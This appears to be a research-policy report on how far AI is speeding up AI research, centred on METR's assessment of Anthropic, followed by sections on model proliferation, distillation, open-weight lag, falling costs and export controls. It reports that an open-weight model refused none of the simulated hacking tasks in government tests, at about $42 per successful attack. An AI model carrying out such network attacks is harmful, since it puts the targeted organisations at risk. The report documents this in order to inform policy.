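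In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means AI is as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking, writing and meetings. The post describes this as very unlikely.

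METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

Anthropic's tests of its models are more informative about which parts of research AI can do. In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. So AI is already far better than people at some experiments with a fixed goal and a clear score.

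In another project, Anthropic gave a group of agents the open question of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents designed all the experiments themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

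Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked several models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whose idea was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's idea above the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model has caught up with people.

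### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Surveys and code counts measure the work that goes into AI research. Faster improvement in the models themselves would be better evidence that the work makes a difference. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for such a speedup, with much better access to a frontier company than outsiders usually get.

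Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. A team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent just over 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

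METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that recent models used only inside Anthropic raised it. This helps explain why the acceleration is harder to see from outside the company. On Epoch AI's public index, even the record score of Claude Fable 5.2 was within the range expected from the existing trend.

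The estimate also depends on the method of analysis. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 with different reasonable choices, and 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has exactly doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models only 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. METR stresses that this guess is very uncertain, and that other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain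 the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

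Mowshowitz infers that the private case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, since METR had seen all the evidence when it chose its conclusions. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have some evidence for the doubling from the index, but must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

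### The dispute over a factor of two

Whether the pace has doubled also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's policy treats AI-driven acceleration as dramatic when progress is both twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research and plausibly caused by the automation of research.

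In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) compares with the public one in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

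METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a filing before its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. The estimate of acceleration is too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, so a threshold of two will always leave room for argument.

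### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity, because researchers supply only some of the inputs. If the other inputs keep growing at their old rates, research labour has to make up the whole difference.

| What speeds up | Assumptions | Factor |
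|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's central estimate is right, and AI is the main cause | 2 |
| Better methods | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2 to 3 |
| Research labour, when the acceleration begins | Labour and experiment compute are equally important, and experiment compute keeps growing at its old rate | 4 to 9 |
| Research labour, after several months | New ideas become harder to find more quickly, and the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate | About 10 |

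If overall progress doubles while compute keeps growing at the same rate, progress in methods must more than double. If training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, as in the earlier figures, effective compute doubles 5.6 times a year, with 2.3 of those doublings from compute and 3.3 from methods. Twice the progress would be 11.3 doublings a year. Compute would still provide only 2.3, so methods would have to provide 9, which is 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra's estimate for this multiplier is 2.5 to 3, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and the share due to AI are uncertain.

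To estimate how much labour faster progress requires, Cotra assumes that methods improve at a rate proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute is no larger than it would otherwise have been, tripling that rate takes nine times as much labour. With Greenblatt's exponents, which give labour slightly more weight, it takes about seven times as much.

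The last step comes from diminishing returns. When methods improve faster, researchers also use up the easy ideas faster. Hiring used to grow quickly enough to sustain the old pace, but it has not sped up to match the new one, so AI has to add more and more labour to stop progress from slowing again. Cotra puts the current figure at roughly tenfold and says it could easily be much higher or lower.

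Cotra compares tenfold uplift to a world where ten days pass for Anthropic's researchers for each day outside. This is more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. It is an extraordinary claim, because Anthropic's staff still have to attend meetings and wait for training runs to finish.

Cotra notes that the figure fits informal reports from Anthropic staff of an uplift of about 12x from internal models. I don't find this agreement very reassuring, because people have estimated their own gains badly in the past. The result is also very sensitive to the starting value. If the calculation starts from METR's estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, methods would need to improve only about 1.7 times as fast, and the labour needed at the start would be about three times the old amount, which is still a large gain but a much more ordinary one.

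### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli disputes that AI caused most of the acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, and Anthropic will want to give them more compute for experiments. Some of the extra progress then comes from the compute. When Tadepalli accounts for this growth in compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

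METR's confidence about training compute doesn't fully answer this objection, because companies use far more compute for experiments than for final training runs. The objection also affects Cotra's calculation, which assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old path. If experiment compute is twice as high as that path implies, each step needs half as much labour. For methods that improve 2.7 times as fast, that means an initial uplift of 3.6 instead of 7.3.

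A defender of METR's figure could reply that AI also accounts for some of the compute, since Anthropic may have bought more chips for experiments because AI had made those experiments more worthwhile. Both sides could then be right, because removing either the AI or the chips would have slowed progress. The distinction still matters for policy. If experiments need that much compute, governments could slow the feedback by limiting the compute that companies use for research, which is the kind of regulation favoured in Tadepalli's analysis.

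It is unclear what happens if AI labour keeps growing and experiment compute doesn't. In formulas like Cotra's and Greenblatt's, more labour always helps, although each doubling of progress takes more of it. But if each idea needs a minimum amount of compute to test, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to estimate how well labour can replace experiment compute was inconclusive. AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with experiments for compute. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

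Anthropic's own account of research gives this objection some support. The company argues that AI can speed up progress without having brilliant ideas, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. In its view, large-scale progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly. If so, a shortage of chips could limit AI systems doing research as much as it limits human researchers.

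### Well-specified tasks at one company

METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, so it has the same limitation as Epoch AI's test for acceleration. Progress may have sped up much less in work where success is hard to score. Models' weak results in METR's November tests, which required them to design useful evaluations, are consistent with this.

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating the narrow capabilities that help improve AI methods from the broad ones that matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to feed back into research. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising training code, and achieve impressive results in mathematics and programming, while its ability to run a business improved slowly.

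So the objection limits what the acceleration means for other work, but it doesn't show that the feedback will stop. The feedback would be more likely to stall if building better AI also required good judgment about which problems to pursue, which Anthropic calls research taste. Anthropic replies that even if Claude lacks this taste, researchers can each direct far more work than before by choosing the directions and leaving the rest to Claude. It also thinks AI may eventually acquire taste, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. The 64% result in its test of next steps is a small piece of evidence for that view.

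METR's assessment also covers only Anthropic, which may not be typical because it makes one of the most popular coding agents and its staff have had early access to its strongest models. OpenAI's growing use of internal coding models suggests that it relies on AI for research too, but nobody has published a comparable estimate of the effect on its progress. If only one company has sped up, the frontier as a whole may not have, unless that company is far enough ahead to set it.

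The objection that self-reports are exaggerated weakens METR's main estimate less than the other common objections do, because that figure, 1.9, comes from test scores. The objection is much more serious for the poll of 130 employees and the 12x figure that Cotra mentions.

### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A doubled pace of progress supports the claims that AI raises research output and that research output raises capability. It doesn't show that the acceleration can continue without more staff and chips, which would require each gain in capability to add enough research effort to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

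Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how much gains in AI capability must raise research effort to keep progress from slowing. They set λ/β to 1 because methods and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. From the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores, they estimate that a 1% improvement in methods adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 15%, so that a 1% improvement in methods raises effort by about 1% (0.065 × 15%).

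The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If the fourfold gain reported in Anthropic's staff poll were accurate, productivity would have grown by 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). And Cunningham and colleagues think that gain is very likely an overestimate.

This conclusion is uncertain because the 15% threshold depends on the assumption that methods improve threefold a year. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, and everything else unchanged, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The estimate of 9% would then be high enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

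The poll also needs a correction in the other direction, because it measured only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour and experiment compute are equally important, four times the labour only doubles research effort, which is 4% per point. Even Cotra's tenfold labour would raise effort only 3.2-fold, or about 7% per point over the same 16 points, and less if the models had gained more than 16 points by then. Cotra's figure is therefore roughly at the lower threshold and about half of the higher one. These are averages, however, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they don't rule out that it soon will be.

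Even if AI research passed the threshold, it might not stay above it. AI is better at improving some parts of model development than others, and the parts it can't improve eventually limit overall progress. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI cuts the cost of one by 90%. The total cost falls by 45%. Making that stage free would raise the saving to only 50%, and AI could then reduce the total further only by helping with the other stage.

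Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary accelerations "growth spurts". Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up of training code is a kind of optimisation that probably has such limits.

Forecasters disagreed about the effects of automating AI research well before METR's assessment. In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about these effects in a pilot study. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that the study was done because some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months. One question was whether, by 2029, effective compute would be growing as much in one year as it normally does in three. If it normally grows 15-fold a year, that would be about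 3,400-fold in one year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Benchmark scores have risen roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, so one can loosely compare the forecast with METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR's central estimate of 2 is well short of a threefold acceleration, but the upper end of its plausible range, 3, would mean that Anthropic had already reached it in 2026.

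## Proliferation: how capable models spread

Even if only one company's research has sped up, other developers soon match what it has achieved. On November 4, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that matched the benchmark score of a Claude model released 64 days earlier. Anyone with enough hardware can now run it. This helps the developers who are behind. It is harder to tell whether it also speeds up progress at the frontier, because that depends on what is spreading.

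### Access, use and control

Diffusion is the spread of access to a given level of capability over time. Adoption is the use of AI by people and organisations. Proliferation is growth in the number of actors who can build or control capable models. The three often happen together, but not always.

Suppose a company offers a strong model on its website for a few dollars a month. This is diffusion, because access spreads to everyone who can pay, and adoption follows if subscribers use the model. But the model has not proliferated, because the company keeps the weights and can refuse requests, raise the price or close an account. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that some services even let customers partly retrain a model while the developer stays in control.

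Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, modify the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Proliferation therefore happens on the day of release, even if hardly anyone adopts the model. Hardware may still limit access in practice. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1.1 terabytes at one byte each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Smaller models lag further behind the frontier, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models for a consumer graphics card trailed it by a year or less.

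If a government steals a model's weights and keeps them secret, the model proliferates with almost no diffusion, because one more actor controls it but that government is the only new user.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Followers can also train comparable models themselves, which gets cheaper every year. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the general pattern with a simple formula:

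p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, fₕ converts money into operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance, p. Cheaper hardware improves fₕ and better methods improve fₐ. Both improvements lower the cost of a given performance, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). They also let developers get more performance from a given budget, which helps the leaders too (the performance effect).

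Suppose performance rises by one point whenever effective compute grows tenfold. A leader spends $1 billion and a follower $10 million, so they are two points apart. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the follower reaches the leader's original level after two years without spending more. By then the leader has also gained two points, so the gap is still two points.

In this basic version of the model, leaders keep their lead but don't widen it. They widen it if they raise their spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret, and Pilz and colleagues think leaders do both. If the leader in the example spends ten times as much after two years, the gap grows to three points.

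The gap between leading developers and latecomers shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can now gain almost nothing by spending more. Latecomers can catch up completely on tasks like this, but not on open-ended ones such as scientific research, where better performance remains useful.

### The falling price of a given score

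Running a model of a given capability also gets cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The yearly fall was smaller for game puzzles (7- to 10-fold) and larger for mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

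In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, the cost fell much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the drop at 725-fold (the rounded prices give 750-fold). At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months.

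This is partly because costs fall fastest soon after models first reach a score. They initially fall about 75-fold a year, a rate that would give a 650-fold drop in 18 months, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition keeps prices close to costs. After they adjusted for cheaper hardware, the remaining decline was about threefold a year, which means better methods contributed more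 than either hardware or shrinking profit margins. The price of the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year and that of the lowest only 1.7-fold, perhaps because developers of strong models made more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

Ordinary progress in methods, at threefold a year, amounts to only about fivefold over 18 months, so it can't explain most of the drop from o3 to Luna. A high starting price and a much smaller, more specialised model could plausibly explain the rest. Other tests show different patterns. On FrontierMath, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

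Customers may not notice any of this in their bills. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. By this measure, prices only about halved each year, and the price of a completed task stopped falling. Reasoning models produce more tokens, and if the price per token halves while a model produces twice as many, the customer pays the same. Zhu's price trend is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, however. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly trend by a factor of about 1.6, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

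Roodman and Bye's measure is the better one for diffusion, because it tracks the lowest cost of getting a fixed level of capability. Although that cost falls quickly, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of using the newest models, which the measure largely leaves out, was rising 3- to 18-fold a year.

### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat its score, then counted the days since. At the start of December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days when its weights came out, because the count rises daily until someone publishes a better open model.

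Open models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on an index like the ECI that covers only cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests, including simulated company networks that a model has to break into. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi did about as well on three new networks as an Anthropic model from June, although neither completed the hardest one.

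| Source | What it measured | Best open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (American) | 177 days |
| Barry | Index of cybersecurity benchmarks, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking tasks, July 2026 | Several leading models | 4–7 months |
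| AISI | Simulated networks, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | About 5 months, from June to November |

How far behind a model appears depends a lot on the test. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's index when it came out. But in July, American and British government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), which included a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

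It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI estimates that the lag on hacking tasks was 6–10 months for most of 2025, so that lag has shrunk. But on Raschka's index, the lag grew from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The frontier also moves faster now. If it gained 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models and gains 14 now, a ten-week lag is more than twice as large a gap in capability as it used to be.

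How far Chinese developers lag is a slightly different question from how far open-weight models lag, because a developer can offer a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. By Raschka's measure, the company was then only one to two months behind the best public American model. American companies may have had stronger unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

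Such a short lag is surprising given the difference in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The expected lag in years is roughly

lag = ln(R) / ln(g)

where R is the leader's advantage in effective compute and g is the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. With a 14-fold advantage and 15-fold yearly growth, the follower should be about a year behind. A three-month lag implies an advantage of only about twofold.

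Comparing two data centres is a crude way to compare two countries, and Chinese developers have other sources of chips. Trade data reported in *The Epoch Brief* of October 8 (Stewart, 2026) suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies may also have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, found more efficient methods, or learned from the leaders' models.

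### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer can do this without access to the teacher's weights:

1. Collect a large number of prompts, such as programming problems.
2. Send them to the teacher and save its answers, along with any reasoning it shows.
3. Throw out bad answers, such as code that fails its tests.
4. Train the student to reproduce the remaining answers, one token at a time.

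In the last step, the developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token. A token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 10%, but only 0.1 at 90%. Pretraining uses the same kind of loss, but web text rarely shows a capable problem-solver working through the tasks the developer cares about.

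*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) shows how well distillation can work when a company distils its own model. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, on answers from R1, and the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition. It scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly with reinforcement learning.

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' outputs can be used to build competitors. In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

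Sources interviewed by Reuters disagree about how much distillation matters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026). An unnamed American official said Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Public evidence can't settle how much distillation helped Moonshot. Amazon, an American company with easy access to chips, is almost three months further behind than Moonshot. That could be because Moonshot had extra help or because it is better at training models. Moonshot probably didn't just copy the model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1. That model came out around the beginning of September and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, which left at most two months to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Moonshot could have distilled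 earlier Claude models, but it would then have needed other methods to get past them. These dates suggest that distillation was one factor among several rather than the main reason for Moonshot's progress, though the officials may have evidence they haven't published.

### How spread could speed up the frontier

As more people get access to AI, more of them pay for it. The revenue buys compute, which makes the next model more capable, and that attracts more customers. The evidence for this loop is good. Todd calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised growth rate of 81-fold. He doubted that this could last, partly because there wasn't enough compute to serve so many customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion by August. The company was spending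 almost $40 billion a year on compute that quarter, so its revenue covered the whole compute bill, though it has other costs too.

But Anthropic earns this money because it controls its models and charges for access. A user who downloads a model and runs it at home pays the developer nothing. The revenue loop therefore supports counting diffusion and adoption as drivers of progress, but it doesn't easily extend to proliferation.

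Competition links proliferation to the frontier more directly. If rivals can offer the same capability a few months later for much less, a company has to keep improving its models to keep its customers. Epoch AI draws this conclusion from the small lead of frontier models over those that run on a personal computer. There is also some evidence that leading companies react to rivals' releases. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to bring some releases forward.

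Competition can bring a release forward without speeding up research. OpenAI had already published results for o3 before R1 came out, so launching o3 sooner would have given the public earlier access without changing what OpenAI could build. Rivalry has a lasting effect on the frontier only if it leads companies to invest more or work better. The extra pressure from open-weight models is hard to measure because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be competing fiercely even without them.

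Newcomers can also discover methods that everyone then uses. DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning method behind R1, called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, a program scores them, and training favours each answer according to how far it beats the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Right answers then get an advantage of +1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. Comparing the answers with each other saves compute because training doesn't need a second large model to estimate how good each answer is.

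Other developers do reuse DeepSeek's work. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a design similar to DeepSeek-V3. But Moonshot was also a follower, and a published method speeds up progress at the frontier only if a leading company adopts it. Leading companies no longer reveal much about their methods. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic can read DeepSeek's papers and probably do, but outsiders can't tell how much they have gained.

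### Why it might only help the followers

Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence that the spread of methods mostly helps developers behind the frontier. Over the two and a half years they studied, the compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. At the frontier, the share of performance due to scale rose from 77% to 88%. Better methods, both shared and secret, therefore helped small models a great deal but the best models much less. However, the study excludes reasoning models, which benefit most from DeepSeek's published training method.

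The spread of capable models could slow progress at the frontier by making it less profitable to lead. If the price of a new level of performance falls by 66% in the first three months, a company that charges $3 for a task at launch can charge only about $1 by the end of that period. That leaves little time to earn back the cost of training, and investors may become less willing to fund the next model. Cloutier and colleagues describe widespread fear of this outcome, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

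Tabarrok (2026) replies in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leaders' models are also rapidly getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A leader can therefore sell last year's capability cheaply and charge a premium for this year's. Events so far support Tabarrok. Open-weight models were only a few months behind throughout 2026, yet Anthropic's spending on compute still grew about fourfold a year. Copying has clearly not destroyed the incentive to lead, though spending might have grown even faster without competition from open models.

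### "AI as Normal Technology"

A different objection is that people and organisations adopt AI too slowly for its spread to change much. The best-known version comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "diffusion" more broadly than here, for the social process through which adoption grows. Their argument has four steps:

1. Better AI methods affect the economy only after people turn them into products and build those products into their work.
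2. This requires changes in habits, organisations and rules, which take a long time however good the technology is.
3. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.
4. The economic effects of AI will therefore take decades, even if capabilities improve quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as a historical example. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories around small motors. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

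Critics pointed to ChatGPT's record growth. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that a company can put software in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once, but people take much longer to change their behaviour. A figure Altman gave the month before illustrates this. Before GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used a reasoning model on a given day, even though the first one had come out almost a year earlier. In a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress, Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks, so high scores alone don't refute their view.

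More recent data show that more people are using AI, and using it more intensively. Bengio and colleagues found that people had adopted AI faster than the personal computer, and Stewart reported in October 2026 that near-daily use had more than doubled. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. None of this shows that hospitals or factories have reorganised around AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about most of the economy.

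Their argument is mainly about economic effects, however. It shows that slow adoption holds back the frontier only if developers can't earn enough to fund frontier research until the whole economy changes. Anthropic's revenue is strong evidence against that premise. At $65 billion, it is less than a thousandth of the world economy, and much of it comes from programming, where customers can adopt new tools quickly. A few industries with deep adoption can pay for frontier research while the rest of the economy is still working out how to use AI.

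### Controls on chips and models

American export controls on advanced chips are meant to widen the compute gap between American and Chinese developers. In 2026, the United States also began to restrict models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

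Limits like these slow diffusion and make distillation harder, since competitors can't query a model that isn't on the market. They also reduce the developer's revenue, which could slow the frontier itself. But they only delay proliferation. Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos 5 so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Five months after Mythos 5 appeared, anyone could download Kimi, which hacked about as well in AISI's tests. It refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

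China may now restrict exports too. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that a draft from October 16 covers 23 AI technologies. The draft would limit the deployment of some models abroad but not access to them through websites or apps. It would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The final rules could greatly affect proliferation because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, the best new open models would come from developers like Amazon, whose models lag by about six months instead of three.

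## General intelligence: what it means and whether it drives progress

It is hard to restrict only the harmful uses of an AI model because the same weights can translate a contract, debug a program and break into a company's network. A system's generality is the range of tasks it can do, as distinct from how well it does each one. AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played better than any person but could do nothing else. An average ten-year-old is far more general but does many things badly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires both breadth and performance, but researchers disagree about how much of each, so they can disagree about whether a given model is already AGI.

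### Where researchers draw the line

The AI Impacts survey uses two thresholds instead of the term AGI. High-level machine intelligence exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents had to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

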